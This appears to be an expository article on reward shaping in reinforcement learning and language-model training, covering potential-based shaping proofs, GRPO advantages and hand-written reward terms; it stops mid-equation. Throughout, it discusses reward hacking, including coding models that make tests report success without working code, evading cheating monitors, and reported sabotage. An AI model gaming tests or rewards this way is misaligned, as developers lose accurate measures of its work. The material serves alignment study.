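# Reward shaping as an alignment technique

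## What reward shaping is and what it changes

Reward shaping means changing the reward that a reinforcement learning system trains on, usually by adding terms to it, while the designers still judge the system by the original task or by what they meant the task to be. It began as a way to speed up learning. A robot that earns a point only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it earns anything, and small extra rewards along the way can shorten that time. Developers of language models now also use shaping to change what a model ends up doing, for example by subtracting points for padding an answer or for passing a test by cheating. That use makes shaping a technique of alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what their designers intend.

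### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, without showing it the right action. The system acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts so that higher rewards become more likely.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a charger in cell 4. The state is the cell the robot is in, and the actions are a step left and a step right. The transitions specify where each action leads. For example, a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, and a step left from cell 1 hits the wall and leaves the robot in cell 1. The reward is 1 for the step into cell 4, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. Together with a discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, these elements form a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. *Theory and Application of Reward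 Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) explains that "Markov" refers to the requirement that the best decision depend only on the current state.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some moment onward:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the straight walk from cell 1 gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by estimating action values, or Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Under the policy "always step right", Q(2, right) is 0.9 and Q(2, left) is 0.729, because stepping left delays reaching the charger by two moves. A learner with accurate Q-values for the best policy only needs to pick the highest-valued action in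 each state. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when they led to better returns.

In a corridor of 100 cells, a robot that chooses left or right by coin toss needs 9,900 steps on average to reach the far end for the first time. Until then, every reward is 0, so no action looks better than any other. Even when the reward comes, the robot has to work out which of those thousands of steps deserve credit for it. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

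A designer might therefore add half a point for every step to the right, which gives the learner a useful signal from its first move. But under the new reward, the best policy never reaches the charger. In the four-cell corridor, walking straight to the charger now returns about 2.17, while shuttling between cells 1 and 2 forever earns half a point on every other step, for a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63.

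The shuttling robot is a small example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It has also occurred in larger systems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learner on a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal and began riding in circles. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a boat-racing game that rewarded collecting items as well as winning. The boat circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. The added reward caused the problem on the bicycle, while the boat was exploiting the game's own reward, which was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted.

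### The same parts in a language model

A language model fits the same scheme with a few changes. In Yang and colleagues' mapping, the state is the task prompt plus the text the model has written so far. An action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the transition appends it to the text. The policy is the model itself, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The reward is normally 0 until the rollout ends, and developers nearly always set γ to 1, so the return is the final score, however long the answer.

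A grader produces that score. It may be a fixed rule, such as a check against the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. It may be a second language model that developers prompt to act as judge. Or it may be a reward model, which developers train on pairs of answers after people (or another model) have marked the better one in each pair. In the usual form, named after Bradley and Terry, the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

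P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A one-point lead means a preference of about 73 per cent, and a three-point lead means about 95 per cent. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

The score then has to change the model. One of the two algorithms that dominate current practice is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the model produces a group of rollouts, the grader scores every one, and the algorithm turns each score rᵢ into an advantage:

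Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with negative advantage, within a limit on how far one update may move the policy. Suppose one of four attempts at a programming task passes the tests. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four pass, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

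Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any bonus that every rollout earns equally, but a penalty that differs between rollouts has an effect even when they all receive the same grade. For example, suppose all four rollouts pass and the developers subtract 0.01 points per thousand tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation scales the tiny differences in penalty up to the usual size of reward differences, so the whole update for that prompt goes into making answers shorter.

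### From Skinner's dog to R + F

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by hand-delivering rewards as its movements came closer to the one they wanted. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces the first printed use of the term to a 1951 article by Skinner on how to teach animals. To teach a dog to hold its head high, the article explains, the trainer picks a line on the wall and gives food whenever the dog's head rises above it. Once that happens often, the trainer picks a slightly higher line and gives food only when the head rises above the new one. Psychologists call this method reinforcement of successive approximations.

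In that procedure, the dog earns food for partial progress, and the standard for earning it rises. Computer scientists adopted these two ideas separately. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) observed that researchers had applied the word "shaping" to a variety of methods, and singled out gradually making a task harder and adding intermediate rewards to the task's own as relevant to their work. Gradually increasing difficulty is now mostly called curriculum learning, while "reward shaping" still refers to adding rewards. Laud's thesis describes feeding an animal when it approaches a lever, before it has ever pressed one, as an artificial reward added to the task's native rewards.

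In formal terms, the designers start with a decision process M, made up of states S, actions A, transitions T, a task reward R and a discount γ. Shaping replaces it with M′:

M = (S, A, T, R, γ)  →  M′ = (S, A, T, R + F, γ)

F is the shaping term, a function of the state, the action and the next state. The learner trains on R + F, and the designers judge the result on R. In the corridor, R gives 1 at the charger and F gives 0.5 for each step to the right. The shuttling policy scored 2.63 in training but 0 on the task.

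By the end of the lesson, Skinner's dog earned food only for the full performance, so its trainer did not face quite this gap. A fixed F applies until the last update, so the reward used in training can differ throughout from what the designers measure. Bahrpeyma accordingly organises the theory around two questions: when is a solution to M′ also a solution to M, and when is M′ easier to solve? *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) addresses the first question by identifying a form of F that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Theorists have studied the second less, and *Unpacking Reward Shaping* notes how little formal work explains the savings in experience that shaping is supposed to bring.

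### What counts as shaping

Bahrpeyma's review, a single-author preprint of August 2026, defines reward shaping narrowly. It sorts methods into four classes by what they do to the task reward. These classes are Bahrpeyma's own, not established terminology. The review describes them for rewards that designers revise during training, but they work just as well for rewards that stay fixed.

Of the four, only adding a term to R is classed as shaping proper in the review. The learner still receives the task reward, and the guarantees that optimal policies stay unchanged apply directly.

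A designer may instead replace R with a substitute, such as the score of a reward model that developers retrain as they collect new human comparisons, or a reward program that a language model has written. Asking whether the substitute preserves the best policy for the original task makes sense only if someone has established a formal link between the two.

Redistribution and relabelling form a separate class. Redistribution spreads an episode's return over its steps without changing the total, as when developers divide a finished answer's single score among its tokens. Relabelling changes the goal used to score each step. If the corridor robot set out for cell 4 and stopped at cell 3, the designer can score the episode as though cell 3 had been the goal, so the failed attempt becomes a successful example of reaching cell 3. Relabelling does not generally preserve the return of the original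 task.

Finally, a method can leave the reward unchanged and instead alter how the learner selects actions, how updates are calculated, how credit is divided among cooperating agents, or which tasks the learner faces.

Any replacement for a reward R can be written as an addition to it, since the new reward R′ equals R + (R′ − R). The change counts as an addition if R exists as a separate number that the learner still receives and the designers can still use to judge the result. Otherwise, it is a replacement. Where people's approval is the real goal and a reward model is the only measure of it, no such R is available.

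Writers on language models use "reward shaping" more loosely. Yang and colleagues define it as modifying or augmenting the base reward, either to speed up learning or to bias the model towards desired behaviour, "without substantially altering the optimal policy". Their examples include terms for a response's length, format, style, grammar and step-by-step progress. Several of these are hard to reconcile with the last part of the definition. If a long answer and a short one are both correct, a length penalty makes only the short one optimal, which is why developers add it. Other papers go further and call a reward "shaped" when someone has capped a reward model's score or transformed it nonlinearly, without adding a second term.

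The narrow usage has the advantage that theorems apply to it, but it excludes much of what alignment researchers do, since they often have no trustworthy R to add to. The broad usage includes that work, but it also covers nearly every reward that anyone has adjusted. Both require the change to act through the numerical reward the learner receives. The table applies the two usages to five common cases.

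| Case | What happens to the reward | Narrow usage | Broad usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress bonus | Designers add a term for steps towards the goal | Shaping | Shaping |
| Length penalty | Designers subtract a term that grows with the length of the answer | Shaping, if they judge the result without the penalty | Shaping |
| Learned reward model | A model's score takes the place of the task reward | Replacement | The base reward; shaping once someone adjusts the score |
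| Curriculum | Nothing; the choice or order of tasks changes | Not shaping | Not shaping, though older work used the word |
| Filtered batch | Nothing for the rollouts that remain; the others drop out of the update | Not shaping | Usually not shaping |

A length penalty can be an F or part of R, depending on why the developers want shorter answers. It is an F if they care only about correct answers and want to save computing time during training, but part of R if they want the finished product to be brief. The training code is the same in both cases. Developers can also get shorter answers in other ways. ThinkPrune, one of the methods in the survey, gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit from one round of training to the next, much as Skinner raised the line on the wall. A discount factor below 1 also favours shorter answers, without changing the reward.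 With γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 500 tokens has a return of about 0.61 at its first token, and one of 1,000 tokens has about 0.37. The survey describes this option as largely unexplored.

A reward model counts as reward shaping in the narrow sense when developers add its score to a task reward rather than use it in place of one. For example, they might grade a program by its tests and add a learned score for readability.

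Filtering, in which developers leave suspicious rollouts out of the update, is the hardest case to classify. It doesn't change the reward of the remaining rollouts, so it is closest to the methods that leave R alone. Under GRPO, though, removing a rollout before the algorithm computes the group's mean changes the advantage of every remaining rollout. For example, if four rollouts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, each success has an advantage of 1. If developers remove one success as a suspected cheat, the advantage of the other, legitimate success rises to 1.41.

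### How shaping differs from reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning algorithm updates a policy using experience with rewards attached. Shaping changes those rewards before the algorithm receives them, so it is neither an alternative to reinforcement learning nor a type of it. The same GRPO code runs unchanged on R or R + F, and a shaping term has no effect unless a learner trains on it. Researchers can therefore change either the shaping or the algorithm while keeping the other fixed, and measure the effect of each.

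It is impossible to identify the shaping term by looking at the learner. The algorithm receives a single number per step or per rollout, which doesn't show which part the designers regard as the task and which part as help. Suppose two teams train on the same number, from the same starting point and random seed, but one describes a penalty for rudeness as shaping and the other describes politeness as part of the task. They would obtain the same model. The distinction between shaping and ordinary reward design therefore depends on the designers' purpose and on what they say they will judge the model by. It matters because it determines what they measure afterwards, but it is weaker still when they can get the same effect by repairing a grader or choosing different training tasks.

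### Two purposes

Designers shape rewards for two conflicting purposes. One is to speed up learning when the task reward is correct but slow to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Abel and Herrmann (2025), uses the example of chess, where a win earns +1, a loss −1 and everything else 0. To give the program earlier feedback, designers might add what the slides call breadcrumbs, such as 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. Abel and Herrmann warn that such rewards can change the optimal behaviour. Here, capturing a queen and five pawns earns as much as winning the game. When the task reward is correct, any change in the optimal behaviour is a defect. The shaping succeeds if the program ends up playing as it would have after much longer training on wins and losses alone.

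In other cases the reward itself is wrong. Suppose developers grade a coding model by whether its program passes a set of tests. The model can write a working program or make the tests report success without one. Both rollouts earn R = 1, so learning faster from R does not help, and it may do harm if the cheat is easier to discover. Yang and colleagues cite a formal result on a related setting, in which a system picks among outputs by a proxy score: as optimisation pressure on the proxy grows, true performance first improves and then declines. They also cite experiments in which models that had learned to exploit their rewards went on to worse misbehaviour, including sabotage.

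A developer who wants to correct the fault might run a monitor (a classifier or judge model that flags suspected cheating) and subtract a point from every rollout it flags. This F is supposed to change which policy is best. A guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same, which was useful in chess, would here guarantee that cheating remains as good as honest work. The developers also need a standard other than R to judge the result, because a model that stops cheating may well pass fewer tests than before. For rewards that have no separate and reliable original behind them, Bahrpeyma lists the possible standards: the intended task criterion, a held-out evaluator, human judgement or another external measure.

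Strictly speaking, only corrective shaping is alignment. A chess program that learns to win after a tenth as many training games still has the same aim. The two kinds of shaping are harder to separate in practice, because no real learner reaches the optimum, and a term that designers added only for speed can still influence which of many passable policies the learner settles on.

Correction also has a drawback. According to the survey, each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, so a sparse reward is harder to hack. For example, under a penalty for flagged cheating, the model gets the same reward for an honest program as for cheating that the monitor misses. Whether the penalty helps depends on whether honest programming or undetected cheating is easier to learn.

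## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some shaping terms cannot change which policy is best, whatever the environment. Researchers looked for them after failures like the one in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a learner had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, gaining reward on the way towards the goal and losing none on the way back. Ng and colleagues showed that several well-known faults of this kind come from bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form.

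### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose an agent starts in state A, from which it can only move to B. From B it can move back to A or on to a goal G, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going straight to G returns 0.9 × 10 = 9, and looping between A and B forever returns 0.

A designer now adds a bonus of 3 for each move from A to B. Going straight returns 3 + 9 = 12. Endless looping collects the bonus on every other step, for a return of 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the best policy never reaches the goal. For a general bonus b, looping wins when

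b/(1 − 0.81) > b + 9

which is true once b exceeds about 2.11.

The trouble is that the agent gains 3 by moving to B and loses nothing by moving back. The designer can fix this by assigning each state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and rewarding changes in that number instead of particular moves:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0. Moving from A to B now adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward, and leaving B subtracts 3, whichever way the agent goes.

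| Reward used in training | A to B | B to A | B to G | Return, straight to G | Return, endless loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 3 for reaching B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Potential of 3 at B | 2.7 | −3 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

The agent still gets an early signal that moving to B is progress, but both returns are the same as without shaping. It gains 2.7 at the first step and loses 3 at the second, but the later 3 is discounted to 2.7, so the two cancel.

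### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues' theorem generalises this. If F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, even a poorly chosen one, then R + F and R have the same optimal policies.

The proof follows the shaping rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only the two ends remain:

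γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever, γᴺ shrinks towards 0, and as long as the potentials stay within some fixed bounds, the first of these terms vanishes. The shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, whatever the agent does. When chance affects where actions lead, the same holds for every path that might occur, so it also holds on average. In terms of action values, for any policy,

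Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the value under R + F. Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. In the example, going from B to G is worth 10 without shaping and 7 with it, while looping from B is worth 0 and −3.

The equation applies to suboptimal policies as well as optimal ones. If a policy falls short of the best return by 2 under R, it also falls short by 2 under R + F. A learner that gets close to the best return under the shaped reward is therefore equally close under the task reward, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum. The course notes *Reward Shaping* make the same point and credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, called the "transformation method", well before reinforcement learning researchers took it up.

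### Where the episode ends

In tasks that end, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this term can change the best policy. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with potential 0 and γ is 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to prefer the state that gives no reward.

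Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but the same problem then arises from the potentials of the states just before the end. The solution is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out. A state in the middle of the task can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it, but its potential must count as 0 if the episode times out there.

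The original bonus of 3 shows why this condition matters. It can be written as a difference of potentials on every move, with Φ(A) = Φ(G) = −15.79 and Φ(B) = −14.21. The move from A to B earns 0.9 × (−14.21) + 15.79 = 3, and both moves out of B earn 0. The only fault is that Φ(G) is not 0. If the designer sets Φ(G) to 0 and keeps the other potentials, the agent receives an extra 14.21 for reaching the goal, which makes up for all the bonuses it gives up by stopping. Going straight then returns 24.79 and looping returns 15.79, a difference of 9, the same as without shaping.

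### What the theorem rules out

The converse half of the theorem is easy to overstate. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based terms are the only additions that are safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment or the task reward. For any other F, there is some combination of transitions and task reward for which training on R + F produces a policy that is suboptimal for R. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also safe, but that isn't an addition.)

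An F that isn't potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in some environments. A bonus of 2 for moving from A to B isn't potential-based, given that Φ(G) must be 0. With this bonus, going straight returns 11 and looping returns about 10.5, so going straight is still best. If the goal were worth 9 instead of 10, going straight would return only 10.1 and looping would be better. The same would happen if the goal were still worth 10 but there were one more cell between B and G. To use the bonus safely, a designer therefore has to know the goal's value and the distance to it, which isn't necessary with a potential.

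According to *Reward Shaping*, the proof of this converse assumes that the transitions could be anything, and Jenner and others reached a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions in 2022.

### A potential is a first guess

If potential-based shaping leaves every action's ranking unchanged, it is not obvious why it would help. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an answer for learners that keep a table of Q-values. After each move, such a learner adjusts the entry for its last action by a fraction of an error, which is the difference between what it now expects and what it expected before. With shaping, the error is

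r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the task reward just received and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The terms can be grouped differently:

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the error of a learner that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. In the A-B-G example, suppose both learners move from A to B for the first time. The shaped learner has a table of zeros and receives 2.7, so its error is 2.7. The other learner receives nothing, but its table starts with 3 in the entries for B, so its error is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two make identical updates as long as they have the same experiences.

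They also act alike if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of those values doesn't change the comparison. The usual methods work this way, such as taking the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one otherwise.

A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. The best guess would be the value of each state under the optimal policy. In the example, that means setting Φ(A) to 9 and Φ(B) to 10. The shaped reward is then 0 for moving from A to B, 0 for moving from B to G and −1.9 for moving from B back to A, so the learner can recognise a mistake from the next reward. A designer who knew these values would not need the learner, but rough estimates can help too. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent lost 1 point per step and attempted moves worked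 80 per cent of the time. They set the potential to minus the estimated number of steps left, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. In another task, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Ng and colleagues reported that shaping substantially reduced learning time.

Bad guesses can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must first find a goal by trial and error. If the starting Q-values are too low, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. It grows only polynomially if the values are too high and actions have predictable results, because the learner lowers its estimate of any action that turns out worse than expected and then tries others. The theorem does not cover this difference, since the optimal policy is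 the same in both cases.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often learn more about a task while training is under way, and may want to revise the potential. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that they can, if they use the potential in force at each moment:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here k counts steps. The sum still telescopes because the agent gives up the same value on leaving a state that it received on arriving. If the designers instead used a potential of 4 when the agent arrived at B and 1 when it left, the agent would gain 3.6 − 0.9 = 2.7 on each loop, which is above the 2.11 at which looping becomes the better policy.

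Bahrpeyma describes how ordinary software can break the pairing by accident. Many algorithms store past moves and train on them again later. If the program updates the arrival term of a stored move to the latest potential but keeps the old departure term, the guarantee fails. If it updates both, each reward has the right form for the current potential, but the learner faces a slightly different problem each time the potential changes. Bahrpeyma also cautions that when a potential depends on the learner's own estimates, as some learned potentials do, the proof applies to a larger system that includes the learner's internal state, and does not establish that the original task keeps its optimal policies.

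A more ambitious idea was to accept any advice at all and have a program turn it into a potential. People find it easier to say "moving right is good" than to assign consistent numbers to every state. A method called dynamic potential-based advice, from Harutyunyan and colleagues, takes such advice as a reward, R_advice, and learns a potential for each pair of state and action, aiming for

Φ(s, a) = −R_advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

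Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R_advice(s, a). Once the potential has converged, the shaping term equals the advice on average. If the advice were a bonus of 3 for moving from A to B, the agent would end up receiving that bonus with no offsetting penalty.

The shaping term is still a difference of potentials, but *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the error in the original argument. That argument assumed that the telescoping sum leaves the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), which Harutyunyan and colleagues set to 0. But a learner choosing an action at time t adds up the rewards from then on, so the sum leaves the current potential, Φₜ(s, a). Because this potential depends on the action, it can change which action looks best.

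The method had seemed to work because its inventors had tested it only with good advice. On a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, they rewarded every move right or down, and the agent learned faster. Behboudian and colleagues added the missing term back, which preserved the optimal policy, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Their own alternative biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces that bias to zero, without changing the reward.

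### Wider forms that are also safe

Recent work has looked for other safe forms of shaping, mainly to make use of curiosity bonuses. These bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps it explore, but the agent can also neglect its task to keep collecting them. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, converted such bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small test environments, the conversion stopped an agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

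The main idea in this work is to add a bonus to the agent's reward and subtract it later. Bahrpeyma describes a generalisation, by members of the same group, in which designers choose when to subtract the bonus. They can do so at the next step, gradually over several steps or at the end of the episode. They must not subtract a bonus before the agent receives it, and they must subtract all of it, adjusted for discounting, by the end of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a bonus of 3 requires a deduction of 3/0.9, or about 3.33, one step later.

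Another method from the group, published in 2025, doesn't require the full bonus to be subtracted later. It compares the learner's estimates of each action's value with and without the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only when it would make a worse action look as good as the best one. This preserved the benefit of curiosity in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, where the earlier corrections had done no better than unshaped exploration. The guarantee holds only if training settles on a stable policy.

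Lidayan and colleagues (2025) define potentials over everything the agent has experienced so far. Some of these potentials, such as the number of different rooms the agent has ever visited, can only rise during training and have an upper limit. With such a potential, the bonuses eventually become too small to matter, and the agent ends up close to optimal for the original task.

These results are consistent with the converse half of the original theorem, which concerns terms that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The newer methods use the agent's history, its estimates or extra assumptions about the task.

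### Why the guarantee cannot correct a wrong reward

All these methods preserve the policy that is best under the task reward R, even when R is mistaken. The earlier coding model earns 1 for passing its tests, whether honestly or by tampering with them. To discourage tampering, the developers assign a potential of −5 to every state in which the model has altered the tests, and 0 to all others. With γ = 1, the model loses 5 when it alters the tests. The potential must return to 0 when the rollout ends, so the model gets the 5 back and its total for cheating is still 1, the same as for honest work.

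To make the penalty last, the developers would have to keep the potential of the final state at −5. That breaks the condition on how episodes end, and amounts to subtracting 5 from the score of every rollout that cheats. Any term meant to change the optimal behaviour, including a hand-written penalty, has to break the theorem's condition somewhere. But breaking the condition does not always change the optimal behaviour. The bonus of 2 in the A-B-G example broke it and left the best policy unchanged. Developers who use a term that breaks the condition have to work out or measure its effect in the environment where they use it.

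Potential-based shaping has no effect in one common way of training language models, GRPO with a single total score for each rollout, if γ is 1 and the potential at the end is 0. The shaping rewards in a rollout then add up to −Φ(prompt). GRPO compares rollouts that share a prompt, so this constant cancels out and the updates are unchanged. A potential can affect training only if the algorithm gives different credit to different steps within a rollout.

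### What finite training changes

When an algorithm credits individual steps, a potential can influence what a model learns before training reaches the optimum. Suppose an agent can finish a task by an honest route worth 10 or a cheating route worth 11, each passing through one intermediate state. The designers assign a potential of 5 to the honest state, −5 to the cheating state, and 0 to the start and end states. The agent starts with all its value estimates at zero, uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

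If the agent tries cheating first, it immediately loses 4.5, and the value of cheating drops below 0. It then tries the honest route, immediately gains 4.5, and stays with that route, whose value approaches 9. If it tries the honest route first, it never leaves. Without shaping, the route it settled on would depend on chance. The designers therefore get an honest agent by using a shaping term that, in theory, cannot change the optimal policy.

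This result holds only if the agent stops exploring. If it sometimes acts at random, it will eventually cheat again and receive the large reward at the end of that route, which includes a refund of 5. Its estimate of the value of cheating then rises to 9.9, above the 9 for honest work, and it switches to cheating, so more training makes this agent less honest. The potential only delays cheating when cheating yields more reward, but it can still be useful when the two routes yield the same reward, because the agent then has no reason to switch.

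Shaping can also behave differently in neural networks than in the theory. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 study by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential made shaping more effective in deep reinforcement learning, although in the idealised theory the constant doesn't change which policy is best. Wiewiora proved his equivalence for tables, where changing one entry doesn't affect the others, so it doesn't establish what happens in a network, where updating one state's value can change the values of many others. Developers who use a potential to speed up learning therefore still need to check the trained model on the task itself, even though the theorem holds.

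### Which changes of reward make no difference

The theorem identifies changes that are safe everywhere. In a known environment many more are safe, and Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), characterised the full set that preserves the optimal policies. The condition can be expressed with the standard equation for optimal values. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as R if each state s has a value V(s), with 0 for final states, such that the average of

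R′(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

equals V(s) for every action that is optimal under R and is lower than V(s) for every other action.

With a bonus of 2, V(A) is 11 and V(B) is 10. At B, moving to G is worth 10 and moving back to A is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, so the condition narrowly holds. With a bonus of 3, V(A) would be 12 and moving back would be worth 10.8, so the condition would fail.

The wider aim of *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* was to find out how much a designer can infer about a reward from different kinds of data. If two rewards produce the same optimal behaviour, a designer cannot tell which one an optimal agent has by watching it. The paper catalogues such ambiguities so that designers can check whether the ones left by their data matter for their intended use. An ambiguity that consists only of potential-based terms is harmless if the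 designers want an optimal policy for the same task.

Keeping the optimal policy is a weaker property than being unhackable. A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's return while lowering the true return. *Defining and characterising reward hacking*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows how demanding unhackability is. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. If the agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum as λ goes from 0 to 1.

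Now take any other policy. Its true return matches that of some mixture, with λ = α, and its proxy return matches that of some mixture, with λ = β. If α is smaller than β, a mixture with λ between them has a higher true return than this policy and a lower proxy return. Switching from the mixture to the policy would then raise the proxy and lower the true return, which is hacking. If α is larger than β, switching in the other direction does the same. An unhackable proxy therefore needs α = β for every policy, which means that

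proxy return = c × true return + d

for some positive c and some constant d. Potential-based shaping satisfies this for a fixed starting state, with c = 1 and d = −Φ(s₀). A proxy that ranks even one pair of policies differently does not.

The coding tests fail this requirement even though honest work is optimal under them. An honest model that always succeeds scores 1 both on the tests and on what the developers want. A model that always cheats scores 1 on the tests and 0 on what the developers want. A third model, which works honestly and succeeds half the time, scores 0.5 on both. If training moves the third model to constant cheating, its test score doubles and its real performance falls to 0. The reward would be unhackable if the model couldn't tamper with the tests and they caught every faulty program, because its test score would then equal its real performance under every policy it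 could follow.

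## Reward terms written by hand

Few designers use potentials when they write reward terms by hand. The usual method is to choose things the agent should do or avoid, give each a number of points, and change the numbers until the trained agent behaves acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the previous year, and 22 said they had refined it by trial and error.

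### Features, weights, training, revision

A team training a car to cross a simulated town first chooses features, the measurable quantities that will add or subtract points. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, driving time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Leaving a feature out gives it a weight of zero. If the team forgets comfort, for example, the reward won't favour gentle braking. Features can also overlap. If the team penalises both collisions and repair costs, it may count the same damage to the car twice.

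Next, the team combines the features, most often in a weighted sum such as

R = w₁ × (metres of progress) − w₂ × (collisions) − w₃ × (harsh braking)

and picks starting values for the weights. In the survey, where people could give several answers, 15 of the 24 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 had borrowed a reward from a publication or shared code, and 10 had started from a performance objective.

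The team then trains a policy and looks at the result. Eighteen respondents had watched the finished agent and 15 had plotted a performance metric. Only two had scored example behaviours, a more direct test of the reward.

Designers then revise the reward and repeat the cycle. Seven respondents had changed the reward to close a loophole that the agent was exploiting, and 13 had changed it because learning had stalled at a poor level. The first kind of change corrects the target and the second is meant to speed up learning, so if designers make both in one formula, it soon becomes hard to tell which terms define the task. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a shaping term that is kept separate from the task reward, or when watching the agent has changed the designers' view of what they want. Otherwise, they object, the designers are adjusting the problem to suit one attempted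 solution.

### How much progress buys one collision

The weights in a reward function determine how much of one outcome makes up for another. Knox's lecture example in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a car 1 point for each stretch of road it covers and deducts 1 point for crashing. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0, so training favours driving and crashing over staying parked.

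A penalty of 5 would make parking better than a certain crash, but the designers also have to decide how much risk is acceptable on trips that usually succeed. Suppose a trip of L kilometres earns S points in proportion to distance, a crash happens halfway and costs c points, and parking earns 0. If the car completes a trip with probability p, driving and parking have the same expected return when

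pS + (1 − p)(S/2 − c) = 0

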